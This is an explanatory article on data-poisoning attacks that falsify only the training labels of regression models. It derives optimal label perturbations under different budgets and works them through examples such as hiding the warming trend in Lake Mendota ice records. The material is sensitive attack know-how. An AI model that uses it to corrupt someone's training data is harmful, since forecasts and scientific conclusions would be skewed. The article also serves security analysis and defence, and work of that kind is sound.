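# Data-poisoning attacks on regression models that alter only training labels

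## What is a label-only attack on a regression model?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The attacker changes the training data but not the training program, so an analyst who follows the usual procedure ends up with a bad model. In a label-only attack, the attacker falsifies only the labels, which are the outcomes recorded for past examples, and leaves every input value unchanged.

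Regression models predict a number. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists electricity-demand forecasting, home valuation and medical-cost prediction as uses of linear regression. Research on poisoning has mostly dealt with classifiers, which assign an input to a category. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) found only one earlier work on poisoning regression models, *Manipulating Machine Learning* by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018).

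### How labels become a model

A training set holds n examples. Each pairs a row of input values x, called features, with a label y, the number recorded as the outcome. Statisticians usually call y the response. Stacking the rows gives the matrix X, with n rows and d columns. If the model has an intercept, one of the d columns is all ones.

A linear model predicts xᵀβ, where β is a vector of d coefficients. The residual of example i is the gap between its label and the model's value, eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared residuals, (1/n) Σ eᵢ². Ordinary least squares means taking the coefficients that make this average as small as possible on the training data. Provided no column of X is a combination of the others, the answer has a closed form:

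β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the fit more stable when features are correlated. It minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖² for some λ > 0, and its solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, as given in Ding (2024), *Linear Model and Extensions*. Many versions, including the one that Jagielski and colleagues attack, penalise the slopes but not the intercept.

The fitted values of least squares are Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the residuals are (I − H)y. The i-th diagonal entry of H is the leverage of example i. CMU's *Lecture 20* (2015), on outliers, describes leverage as the influence of a label on its own fitted value. With one input and an intercept, it equals 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)², so it grows as an example moves away from the average input. Leverages add up to d. They depend only on X, so a label-only attacker can exploit them but cannot change them.

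Now suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the clean labels, so that the learner trains on y + δ. Subtracting the clean fit from the poisoned one gives

β̂(y + δ) − β̂(y) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀδ

How far a given change to the labels moves a least-squares model doesn't depend on the clean labels, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the shift exactly without seeing any true labels. The same is true of ridge regression if λ is fixed in advance, but not if the analyst tunes λ on the poisoned data, because λ then depends on the labels.

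### A three-point example

For training inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 2 and 3, the least-squares line is 2 + x, which passes through every point. Suppose an attacker raises the last label from 3 to 4. XᵀX is diagonal, with entries 3 and 2, and Xᵀδ is (1, 1), so the intercept rises by 1/3 and the slope by 1/2.

| Input | Clean label | Label after the attack | Fitted value after the attack | Residual after the attack |
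|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 7/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 23/6 | 1/6 |

The fitted value at the altered point rises by 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, which is that point's leverage, leaving a residual of 1/6. The largest residual in the table is at the middle example, whose label the attacker did not change.

If the attacker had raised the middle label instead, the intercept would still have risen by 1/3, but the slope would not have changed. Ridge regression weakens the original attack. With λ = 1 on the slope and no penalty on the intercept, the slope rises by 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the fitted value at the altered point rises by 2/3.

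### The four choices that define an attack

In a label-only attack, the attacker can change only the training labels. These attacks differ in which labels the attacker can change and by how much, and in the attacker's goal and knowledge.

The number of labels an attacker can alter depends on how the data was collected. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely let the attacker control more than 20% of the training set, on the grounds that someone who joins a crowdsourcing project controls only a few of its participants. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, think this limit is too low for sensor data. Operators tend to buy from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same flaw, and compromising each additional device takes almost no extra effort. Both groups argue from plausibility,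 and neither measures how much of a real training set an attacker has ever controlled.

The budget limits the perturbation δ, and its form matters as much as its size. Suppose the attacker in the three-point example wants the steepest possible slope. If they can change one label by at most 1, the slope rises by 1/2. If they can change every label by at most 1, they lower the first and raise the last, and the slope rises by 1. If the Euclidean length of δ can be at most 1, they split the change between the two end points, and the slope rises by about 0.71. These differences make it hard to compare papers that state budgets in different forms. Most papers also restrict labels to a believable range because, as Müller and colleagues remark, a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius would raise suspicion.

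A targeted attack aims to change one or a few chosen coefficients or predictions, while an indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error over all predictions. Security researchers often call these integrity and availability attacks, respectively. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also distinguish attackers who want a particular kind of error, such as overestimates, from those who accept any kind. They add that most attackers will also want to avoid detection, because a defender who notices the poisoning may discard the whole training set. One can write any of these aims as a bilevel problem, an optimisation over the data that contains the learner's own fitting problem.

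The terms for an attacker's knowledge have different meanings in different papers. Jagielski and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained coefficients. Their black-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data or the coefficients, and can collect substitute data. Müller and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker who does not even know what type of regression model the victim uses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows everything about the data and the model but does not know the defence.

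### Changing labels, changing features, adding records

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attackers who can modify only labels, only features, or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey of attacks on neural networks by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses the same division and notes that feature-only attacks are also called clean-label attacks. An attacker who can change both features and labels has every option a label-only attacker has and more, so results about feature-and-label attacks need to be checked again before they are applied to label-only attacks.

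Whether the attacker edits existing records or inserts new ones is a separate question, and most attacks in the regression literature insert them. Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker add a limited number of invented examples, with any features and labels within the normal range. The attack of Müller and colleagues is harder to classify because it adds rows to X without inventing any feature values. It takes the features of genuine records from a substitute dataset, gives each record a false label, and appends the results to the training set.

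In the three-point example, adding a false record moves the line less than editing a label. If an attacker keeps the three clean records and adds a fourth, with input 1 and label 4, the fitted value at that input rises by 5/11, compared with 5/6 when the old label was overwritten. The rise is smaller because the honest record at the same input still pulls the line back. But unlike someone who can only edit labels, an attacker who can insert records can give a false label as much leverage as they like by choosing an input far from all the others. Editing labels is easier to conceal, because the number of records and every feature value stay the same, so a check that looks only at features can't detect it.

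### Continuous labels and class labels

In a two-class problem, an attacker can falsify a label only by flipping it, so the size of an attack is the number of labels flipped. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) therefore measures robustness by the smallest number of label changes that makes the model assign a chosen test point to the class the attacker wants. In one of its examples on handwritten digits, relabelling two training images of a 0 as 4s is enough to make the model classify a test image of a 0 as a 4.

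In regression, the number of altered labels is much less informative, because a meter reading 1% too high and one ten times too high each count as one. The attacker chooses how far and in which direction to move each label within reach, and can spread the damage over thousands of records in changes too small to stand out individually. Choosing which classes to flip is a combinatorial problem, but a numerical label can change by any small amount, so the attacker can use derivatives to search for damaging values. Jagielski and colleagues started from attacks on classifiers that fixed each poisoned example's class at the outset and adjusted only its features. They used derivatives to adjust the label as well, which they consider a significant improvement.

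### Chosen errors and random errors

Labels contain mistakes even without an attack. If the mistakes average zero and are unrelated to the features, least squares still gives the right coefficients on average, and the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. An attacker can choose errors that correlate with the features, so their effect on the coefficients need not shrink with more data.

Label errors chosen by an attacker can distort a model far more than random errors of the same size, even when the errors are small. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half with input −1 and half with input 1, and every label is wrong by one unit. If the signs of the errors are random, the fitted slope is typically off by about 0.01. If an attacker gives each error the same sign as its input, the slope is off by 1, a hundred times as much. So how well a model handles random label noise is poor evidence of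 how well it will handle labels chosen by an attacker.

Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, place "strategic noise" between random error and sabotage. It arises when people misreport their own labels to get better treatment from the model. If the person at input 1 in the example reports truthfully and gets a fitted value that is too low by r, they can raise it to the true value by overstating their label by 1.2r, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Such a person stops lying once it no longer improves their own prediction, and Chen and colleagues design fitting rules with that property. These rules don't guarantee that a saboteur will report truthfully, because a saboteur doesn't care how accurate their own prediction is.

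### Who could falsify outcomes and nothing else

A label-only attack requires a setting in which outcomes and inputs come from different sources, or in which only the outcomes are exposed. Electricity load is probably the clearest example. A utility may take temperatures from a weather service and the load from its own meters and databases, so somebody who tampered with the load history would be altering labels. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates such attacks on a standard linear model for load forecasting. Inflated past loads lead the utility to over-forecast, at a potentially severe cost, and deflated ones lead it to under-forecast, which raises the risk of brownouts. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, also lists retail, airline-demand, election and stock-price forecasts as vulnerable to injected data. In all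 these areas, however, an attack may not be label-only, because many forecasting models use yesterday's outcome to predict today's, and tampering with the history then corrupts both features and labels.

Labels can also be falsified through self-reports, and there is evidence that people misreport in practice. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study of regression in which participants misreported more under ordinary least squares than under a rule designed to encourage honesty. They also cite the fashion chain Zara, whose store managers often inflated their shipment requests when popular items were scarce. Those requests fed the company's demand forecasts. The Zara example is the closest to a documented case, but it fits imperfectly. The managers wanted stock for their shops and weren't trying to disrupt the forecast. Also, the company combined their requests with historical sales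 data to predict demand, so the requests may have served as features rather than labels.

Labels can also come from outcome records that another organisation keeps. Müller and colleagues imagine a malicious contributor to a medical dataset that 59 parties assembled, and Jagielski and colleagues imagine patients' devices sending false sensor readings to a system that adjusts treatment. A contributor of whole patient records could also falsify the features, so altering only the labels would be that person's choice.

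None of these works documents a real attacker who falsified only the training labels of a regression model. Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has already occurred in real life, but they cite two papers that they list elsewhere as work on classification. The practical demonstrations listed by Jagielski and colleagues, which include attacks on spam filters and malware detectors, are not regression cases either. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A company that found its outcome records altered would have little reason to disclose it, and a well-made attack might pass for ordinary forecasting error.

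## How can altered labels move one chosen coefficient or prediction?

People read a regression coefficient as the strength of a relationship, so an attacker may want to change a single one. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020) notes that inflating a coefficient makes its feature look more important than it is. Other attackers want to change one prediction, such as the value a model assigns to their own house. With least squares, an attacker who can falsify only labels can use a short formula to find the smallest label changes that achieve either goal.

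### The attacker's problem and the learner's

The formula comes from a more general problem. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, write a poisoning attack as a bilevel problem. Let D₀ be the clean training set, D the set the attacker puts in its place, and θ̂(D) the model the learner fits to D. The attacker chooses D to

minimise R(θ̂(D)) + E(D, D₀), subject to θ̂(D) being the learner's best fit to D.

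R is the attacker's risk, which measures how far the fitted model is from the one they want. It can be the distance from a target model, or it can be zero if the model has the desired property and infinite otherwise. E is the attacker's effort, usually a measure of how much D differs from D₀. The attacker may also face fixed limits, such as a maximum number of altered records.

The constraint makes the problem difficult because every candidate D leads to a different fitted model. Mei and Zhu point out that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time. For learners with a convex objective, they replace the inner fitting problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy. Those equations usually give the attacker only a gradient to follow step by step, but in least squares the attacker can solve them directly.

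When the learner trains on y + δ, the closed form in the previous section gives

β̂(y + δ) = β̂ + Aδ, where A = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

and β̂ is the clean fit. The inner problem has disappeared, and the fit is linear in the false labels: doubling δ doubles the shift, and the shifts from two separate perturbations add up. Changes to features have no such property, because X also appears inside the inverse. When the attacker in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* adds one invented record to move one coefficient, the resulting problem has a ratio of two quadratic functions as its objective. It still has a closed-form solution, but a more complicated one.

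Most targeted attacks aim at a single number that one can write as cᵀβ̂ for some vector c. If c has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere, the number is coefficient j. If c is an input x₀, it is the prediction at x₀, and if c is the difference between two inputs, it is the gap between their predictions. A perturbation δ moves the number by

cᵀAδ = zᵀδ, where z = X(XᵀX)⁻¹c.

The entry zᵢ is the weight of label i, which is how much the target moves when that label rises by one. If the target is the prediction at training example i, then zᵢ is that example's leverage. The weights depend on the features and the choice of target, but not on the labels.

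### The cheapest false labels

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the target by t. (To lower it, they reverse the sign of every label change.) The best perturbation depends on how they measure its size. The 2-norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the 1-norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the uniform norm is the size of the largest change.

| Measure of size | Cheapest perturbation | Size |
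|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | Change each label in proportion to its weight: δ = t·z/‖z‖² | t/‖z‖ |
| 1-norm | Change only the label whose weight is largest in size | t divided by the size of that weight |
| Uniform norm | Change every label by the same amount, in the direction of its weight's sign | t/‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights |

The 2-norm result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a given length of δ, the product zᵀδ is largest when δ points in the same direction as z. A 1-norm limit caps the total change across all labels, so the attacker should put all of it on the label with the most effect per unit. A uniform limit caps the change to each label separately, so the attacker should change every label by the full amount. Mei and Zhu give the 2-norm and 1-norm solutions for a single coefficient. Zhu (2018) states the same problem for a general p-norm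 in his lecture slides, *Machine Teaching and its Applications*. The uniform attack is the case where p is infinite.

Another budget lets the attacker change k labels, each by at most Δ. Changing label i contributes a shift of at most Δ|zᵢ|, and the contributions add, so the largest possible shift is Δ times the sum of the k largest |zᵢ|. The attacker can choose the labels by sorting the |zᵢ| and taking the top k, without searching through combinations of records. A defender can use the same maximum as a guaranteed limit, since no attack within the budget can cause a larger shift.

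Real labels often have a plausible range, so the attacker can move some further than others. The attacker should therefore rank labels by weight multiplied by how far each can move in the needed direction. A label with a large weight is of little use if the attacker needs to raise it and it is already at the top of its range.

In the previous section's three-point example, the weights for the slope are −1/2, 0 and 1/2. Under the example's three budgets, the slope shifts by the largest absolute weight, the sum of the absolute weights and ‖z‖, respectively.

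An attacker may also accept less than the full shift. If the risk is half the squared distance from the goal and the effort is μ/2 times the squared 2-norm of δ, the perturbation that minimizes their sum is t·z/(‖z‖² + μ). This is a scaled-down version of the earlier perturbation, and the shift it produces falls further short of the goal as μ grows.

### Hiding the warming of a lake

Mei and Zhu try the attack on yearly counts of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000. The 101 points have a least-squares slope of about −0.1 days per year, which indicates warming, and the imaginary attacker wants to hide it by bringing the slope up to zero. (The experiment repeats a condition from the paper's derivation, a slope of zero or less, which the clean data already satisfy. Zhu's slides state the intended condition, a slope of zero or more.)

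The middle year is 1950, and the squared distances of the years from it add up to 85,850. The weight of each label is therefore (year − 1950)/85,850, and the attacker needs t = 0.1. The 2-norm attack changes each label by 0.1 × (year − 1950), so it subtracts 5 days from the label for 1900, adds 5 days to the label for 2000, and makes proportionally smaller changes in between. The 1-norm attack changes only the label for one end year, by 0.1 × 85,850/50, or about 172 days. The distances from 1950 add up to 2,550, so the uniform attack changes labels by 0.1 × 85,850/2,550, or about 3.4 days each.

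| Attack | Years altered | Largest change in one year | Total days falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | 172 | 172 |
| 2-norm | 100 | 5 | 255 |
| Uniform | 100 | 3.4 | 337 |

The year 1950 has zero weight, so changing its label would not change the slope. The 2-norm and uniform attacks leave the average label unchanged, so they flatten the line by pivoting it about its midpoint. The 1-norm attack also flattens the line, but it raises the average label, which lifts the line by 1.7 days.

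Mei and Zhu report the slopes and plot the altered points, but they don't list the changes or run a uniform attack. Their reported results fit these figures. Their 2-norm attack pivots the points, their 1-norm attack changes only the rightmost one "by a lot", and both produce a slope of zero. In Zhu's slides, the vertical axis stops at 140 days for the clean data but runs to 300 for the 1-norm attack, which is about the range needed to show an ordinary winter plus 172 days.

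The exact figures are uncertain because the published slope has only one decimal place. The slope could be between −0.05 and −0.15, and every change scales with it, so the single altered year could need from 86 to 258 extra days. *History of Madison Lakes Ice Duration* (Knox, 1995) gives official counts for the first 95 of the 101 winters, which narrow this range a little. A line fitted to those counts has a slope of only about −0.06. The slope for all 101 winters reaches −0.1 if the last six averaged about 87 days of ice, compared with 101 days for the first 95. That is plausible, since the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *Madison Lakes Ice Summary* (2009) gives just 47 days for the winter of 1997–98. Because that winter is near the end of the series, the weight formula shows that its extreme count alone lowers the slope by about 0.03, the same effect a false count of 47 days would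 have.

An attacker can also target a prediction. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the model's forecast for 2010 by 10 days. The weight on each year's label is now 1/101 + 60 × (year − 1950)/85,850, which is positive from 1936 onwards and negative before that. The labels at the two ends of the series no longer have equal influence, since the weight is 0.045 for 2000 and −0.025 for 1900. If the attacker changed only the label for 2000, it would have to increase by about 223 days. The 2-norm attack adds 8.7 days to the label for 2000 and subtracts 4.8 from the label for 1900, while the uniform attack changes every label by about 5.2 days.

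### Which budget describes a real attacker?

On the lake data, the 1-norm attack falsifies the fewest total days but is absurd in practice. The longest ice cover on record lasted 161 days, according to the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota*, so adding 172 days to the last year would break the record even if that winter had no ice. Subtracting 172 days from the first year would have the same effect in the formula, but the lake had only 107 days of ice in the winter of 1900–01, so the altered label would be negative. Splitting the change equally between the two years falsifies the same total number of days and still requires two changes of about 86 days.

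A 1-norm budget makes sense when the attacker pays by the unit, for example by bribing someone for each falsified megawatt-hour, and no one checks whether individual records are plausible. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts inspect extreme data items because their 1-norm attack changed one. This helps only if the attacker concentrates the damage, and an attacker who knows about the inspection can spread the same shift over many records.

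The uniform budget suits an attacker who has access to the whole record and wants to keep every entry within ordinary error. Lake ice records are a good example because people judge the dates by eye. Knox writes that areas near the shore often have ice for several days before the whole lake freezes. In *Madison Lake Ice*, the Wisconsin State Climatology Office explains that the rules for dating were passed down orally, and it questions how scientific the dates are. A change of three or four days in a single winter would be hard to dispute. But the counts are whole numbers, so the attacker can't change each year by exactly 3.4 days. With the slope at −0.1, a limit of 3 days per year can't hide the decline even if the attacker alters every year, while a limit of 4 days can if the attacker alters 61 years.

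Most real attackers are probably limited both in how many records they can reach and in how far they can move each one. The rule of the k largest weights applies directly to this case. For the lake, again assuming a slope of −0.1, it gives the following trade-off.

| Largest change allowed in one year | Fewest years the attacker must alter |
|---|---|
| 50 days | 4 |
| 20 days | 9 |
| 10 days | 19 |
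| 5 days | 44 |
| 4 days | 61 |

The years to alter are always those closest to the two ends of the series. If no winter may exceed the 161-day record, the number of days that can be added to each winter also matters. The attacker could add 114 days to the 47-day winter of 1997–98, which would raise the slope by about 0.06, more than half of the increase they need. A winter at the very end of the series has slightly more weight, but if it was already long, altering it might raise the slope much less.

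The 2-norm is harder to match to a practical limit and is popular largely because it is mathematically convenient. But if honest labels scatter around the true line in a bell curve with standard deviation s, the ratio ‖δ‖/s determines how well the best possible test could tell poisoned labels from clean ones. For the lake, ‖δ‖ is about 29 days, and the residuals from a line through Knox's 95 winters have a standard deviation of about 14 days. An observer who knew both the true line and the exact pattern of the attack could correctly guess whether the labels were poisoned about 85% of the time. An ordinary analyst, who knows neither, would do worse. The 2-norm attack also leaves every residual unchanged, because the changes to the labels lie on a straight line.

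An attacker can find the best pattern of label changes from the features alone, but needs some knowledge of the clean labels to choose its size. To hide a trend, for example, the attacker must know how steep it is. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker has the clean data and complete knowledge of the learning algorithm, and they call the latter a strong assumption. An attacker with only a rough estimate of the slope can aim past zero to be safe, and the extra change to the labels is proportional to the overshoot.

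### Which coefficients are easiest to move?

When a model has several features, the size of the label changes needed to move one coefficient depends on how much its feature overlaps with the others. Let r be the residuals from regressing column j of X on the other columns. The weights on the labels for coefficient j are r/‖r‖², and the smallest change in 2-norm that shifts the coefficient by t is δ = t·r, with size t‖r‖. If feature j is nearly a linear combination of the others, r is short and small label changes are enough.

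The same quantity determines a coefficient's standard error, which is s/‖r‖, where s is now the standard deviation of the residuals. So the smallest 2-norm change that brings a coefficient to zero is s times the number of standard errors between the coefficient and zero. The lake's trend was easy to erase because it is only about two standard errors from zero. A trend ten standard errors from zero, with the same scatter, would need a perturbation about five times as long.

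A large dataset gives good protection against an attacker who can alter only one label, but almost none against one who can alter them all. If the number of records doubles and the features keep the same spread, an attacker limited to one label must change it twice as much to move the coefficient or prediction by the same amount. In a uniform or 2-norm attack, the change needed per label stays the same because the attacker has twice as many labels to alter.

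The attacker in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* wants to change one coefficient while disturbing the others as little as possible. An attacker who can alter every label can do this without optimisation. Adding Xv to the labels changes the coefficients by exactly v, so the attacker can set any coefficient to any value and leave the rest unchanged. This generally takes a larger perturbation than t·r, which allows the other coefficients to change.

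### How ridge regression changes the weights

Ridge regression replaces A with (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. If the analyst fixes λ in advance, the fit is still linear in the labels, so all the rules above apply with new weights, z = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹c. If the intercept is unpenalized, its diagonal entry in λI is zero.

For the lake, the ridge penalty changes each year's weight in the slope from (year − 1950)/85,850 to (year − 1950)/(85,850 + λ), so each false day moves the slope less. But the penalty also shrinks the clean slope by the same factor, so the attacker needs a smaller shift to reach zero. These effects cancel, and the false labels that hide the decline under ordinary least squares also hide it under ridge regression, whatever λ is.

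Ridge regression reduces the largest possible coefficient shift much more when features are correlated. Take two features with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.99, measured on n records. Under ordinary least squares, a label perturbation of 2-norm √n, the same size as changing every label by one unit, can move the first coefficient by up to 7.1, compared with 1 if the features were uncorrelated. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1n cuts the largest shift from 7.1 to 0.8. However strongly the features are correlated, a perturbation δ can never move the whole vector of penalised coefficients by more than ‖δ‖/(2√λ).

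This protection limits how far a coefficient can move, but not which conclusions an attacker can reverse. In the two-feature example, the penalty shrinks both the difference between the coefficients under clean labels and the effect of false labels on that difference by a factor of 11. An attacker therefore needs exactly the same false labels as without the penalty to change which feature appears more important.

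## How does an attacker find the labels that raise overall error most?

An indiscriminate attacker doesn't care which predictions go wrong, or in which direction, as long as the total error is large. Jagielski and colleagues have such an attacker maximise the error on a validation set that contains no poisoned records, and the same goal suits someone who can alter only labels. Let X_val hold the validation inputs, and let r be the vector of clean errors, meaning the clean model's predictions minus the true validation labels. Because the fit is linear in the labels, a perturbation δ changes the predictions by Mδ, where M = X_val A. The total squared error becomes

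‖r + Mδ‖² = ‖r‖² + 2rᵀMδ + ‖Mδ‖²

The same formula applies to ridge regression, with A as the ridge matrix from the previous section. Results below without a named source are derived from this formula.

### Why total error is harder to maximise than a single prediction

In a targeted attack, the objective is linear in δ, so the attacker moves as far in the single best direction as the budget allows. Finding the labels that raise overall error most is harder because the total squared error is a convex function of δ, shaped like a bowl. Every step downhill leads towards the bottom, but the attacker wants the highest point on the rim, and which part of the rim an uphill search reaches depends on where it starts.

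In the simplest case, the attacker can change one label by at most c, and there is one validation point, whose clean error is r. If changing the label by δ changes the error at that point by mδ, the squared error is (r + mδ)². This has a local maximum at δ = c and usually another at δ = −c, but only one of them gives the larger error. With n labels, there can be as many as 2ⁿ local maxima.

The attacker's main advantage is that M has low rank. It has one column for every training label, but the labels affect predictions only through the d coefficients, so its rank is at most d. An attacker who falsifies 10,000 training labels for a model with five coefficients is in effect choosing five numbers.

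The best indiscriminate attack is always the best targeted attack on some combination of coefficients. This follows from a result in *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization*, where Soltanalian and Mousavi (2026) prove that any point that maximises a convex function of a few linear combinations also maximises some linear function of them. If δ* is the best perturbation, the weights on the labels are the entries of Mᵀ(r + Mδ*). If the attacker knew the right target, the previous section's rules for each budget would immediately give the best perturbation. How hard that target is to find depends on the budget.

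### A limit on the length of the perturbation

Suppose the 2-norm of δ can be at most ε. Optimising a quadratic function over a ball is the trust-region problem, named after methods that trust a quadratic approximation only within some distance of the current point. It is unusual among problems with many possible peaks because a simple test identifies a global solution. *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems* (2015) gives the test for minimisation. With the signs reversed, a perturbation of length ε is the attacker's global optimum if and only if some number μ satisfies

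(μI − MᵀM)δ = Mᵀr and μ ≥ σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The equation requires the gradient of the error to be parallel to δ. This also happens at lower peaks, which the inequality rules out.

To find the solution, the attacker writes M as a sum of terms σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Each vⱼ is a pattern of label changes of length one, each uⱼ is the pattern of prediction changes that it causes, also scaled to length one, and σⱼ is the size of the effect. There are at most d terms. For any μ above σ₁², the equation gives

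δ = Σⱼ [σⱼ(uⱼᵀr)/(μ − σⱼ²)] vⱼ

As μ rises from σ₁², the length of this vector normally falls from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value of μ gives length ε. The attacker can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) analyses this root-finding problem. *A comparison of eigenvalue-based algorithms and the generalized Lanczos trust-region algorithm* (2021) describes an alternative by Adachi and colleagues, which obtains μ as the rightmost eigenvalue of a matrix with twice as many rows as the problem has unknowns. The decomposition leaves at most d unknowns, so the attacker's matrix has at most 2d rows.

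The exception is known in optimisation as the hard case. If r has no component along u₁, the formula contains no v₁ term, and the vector it gives may be shorter than ε even at μ = σ₁². If it is, the attacker adds a multiple of v₁ large enough to bring the length to ε. Adding or subtracting this multiple gives the same error, so there are two best attacks.

The largest singular value also gives a quick estimate of the damage, because the greatest possible rise in total squared error lies between σ₁²ε² and σ₁²ε² + 2ε‖Mᵀr‖. When the budget is small, the term containing r dominates, and the attacker does best by enlarging errors that the model already makes. When the budget is large, the clean errors hardly matter, and the best perturbation is close to v₁ or −v₁.

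This exact solution depends on the closed-form formulas for least squares and ridge. Elastic net has no such formula, so Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, use a gradient-based search for the same attack with a 2-norm budget.

### Errors inside and outside the training range

If the attacker measures error at the training inputs against the clean labels, then X_val = X, and M is the matrix H whose diagonal holds the leverages. Least-squares residuals are orthogonal to every column of X, so the term 2rᵀMδ vanishes and the total squared error rises by ‖Hδ‖². H is a projection, which never lengthens a vector, so the rise is at most ε². The attacker reaches that limit with any δ of length ε that is a linear combination of the columns of X. If the model has an intercept, one such δ raises every label by the same amount.

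As with a single coefficient, more data doesn't protect against an attacker who can alter every label. If the changes have a root-mean-square size of one unit, the attacker can raise the mean squared error by one unit for any n. Random errors of the same size raise it by only d/n on average, which is about a fiftieth as much for a straight line fitted to the 101 winters of lake data.

Predictions away from the training inputs can move much further. Take a line through the origin, trained at inputs −1, 0 and 1 and tested at 3. The labels have the same weights on the slope as in the earlier three-point example, so their weights on the prediction at 3 are three times as large, at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The length of this weight vector, about 2.12, is the furthest a label change of norm 1 can move the prediction. As in that example, the attacker splits the change between the two end labels, and the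 slope rises by 0.71. Assuming least squares, the total squared error at the three training inputs rises by 1. The prediction at 3 moves three times as far as the prediction at 1, and if the clean prediction at 3 was exact, its squared error rises from 0 to 4.5.

If the clean prediction at 3 was already too high by 1, the same attack raises the squared error from 1 to about 9.7. Reversing the sign of every label change would raise it only to about 1.3. The attacker therefore needs some idea of whether the model's predictions are already too high or too low. A targeted attacker can ignore this when choosing a direction.

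The prediction at any input x₀ can move by at most ε times the square root of x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀. At a training input, the expression under the root is the leverage, which can't exceed 1. Far from the training data, it has no upper limit, because no training points constrain the line there and the effect of a slope error grows with distance.

For a whole validation set, σ₁² has a similar meaning. Shifting the coefficients by one unit in some direction can change both the validation predictions and the training predictions. σ₁² is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the validation change to the training change, with each change measured as a sum of squares. A model is therefore most vulnerable when its users apply it to inputs that vary in ways the training inputs barely did.

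Ridge regression reduces σ₁ but increases the clean errors, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose the true labels in the example lie exactly on a line through the origin with slope b. With λ = 1, the ridge prediction at 3 is 2b instead of 3b, and a label change of norm ε can move it by up to 1.41ε. For positive b, the attacker lowers the prediction further, so the worst error is b + 1.41ε, compared with 2.12ε for least squares. Ridge therefore has the larger worst error when b is more than about 0.71ε. With ridge, the increase in total squared error at the training inputs can also exceed the ε² limit. For b = 1 and ε = 1, the attack raises it by about 1.07.

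### A separate limit on each label

Now suppose each label can move by at most c in either direction. The permitted perturbations form an n-dimensional box, and at least one corner of the box maximizes the error. With all other labels fixed, the error is an upward-curving parabola, or constant, in the remaining label, so it is highest at one end of that label's range. Starting from any perturbation, an attacker can therefore move each label in turn to the end that gives the higher error and reach a corner where the error is at least as high as at the start. The same argument applies when the ranges differ between labels.

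This reduces an infinite set of choices to 2ⁿ, which is still too many to check one by one. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (Hladík, Černý and Rada, 2019) notes that maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general. That result doesn't settle whether the problem is also hard for regression, where M has a special form, but a short derivation does.

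Finding the training labels that raise validation error most is NP-hard in general, because the maximum-cut problem can be written as a case of it. Given a network of points and links, the model has one feature for each point. There is one training record for each feature, with a 1 for that feature, zeros elsewhere and a clean label of 0. Each validation record represents a link, with 1 for one of its two points, −1 for the other and a true label of 0. Changing the training labels by ±1 sets each coefficient to 1 or −1. A validation record then has a squared error of 4 if its two points received opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The worst attack therefore divides the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the maximum-cut problem. The construction needs as many features as points, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for models with few coefficients.

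When d is fixed, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. Hladík and colleagues prove this for any quadratic objective of fixed rank, including one with a linear term such as 2rᵀMδ. Their method projects the box into a low-dimensional space, where it forms a polytope called a zonotope. For the attack, this can be the d-dimensional zonotope of all coefficient shifts the attacker can cause. Total error is a convex function of the shift, so its maximum is at a vertex. The classical bound on the number of vertices, which Soltanalian and Mousavi give, grows in proportion to n^(d−1).

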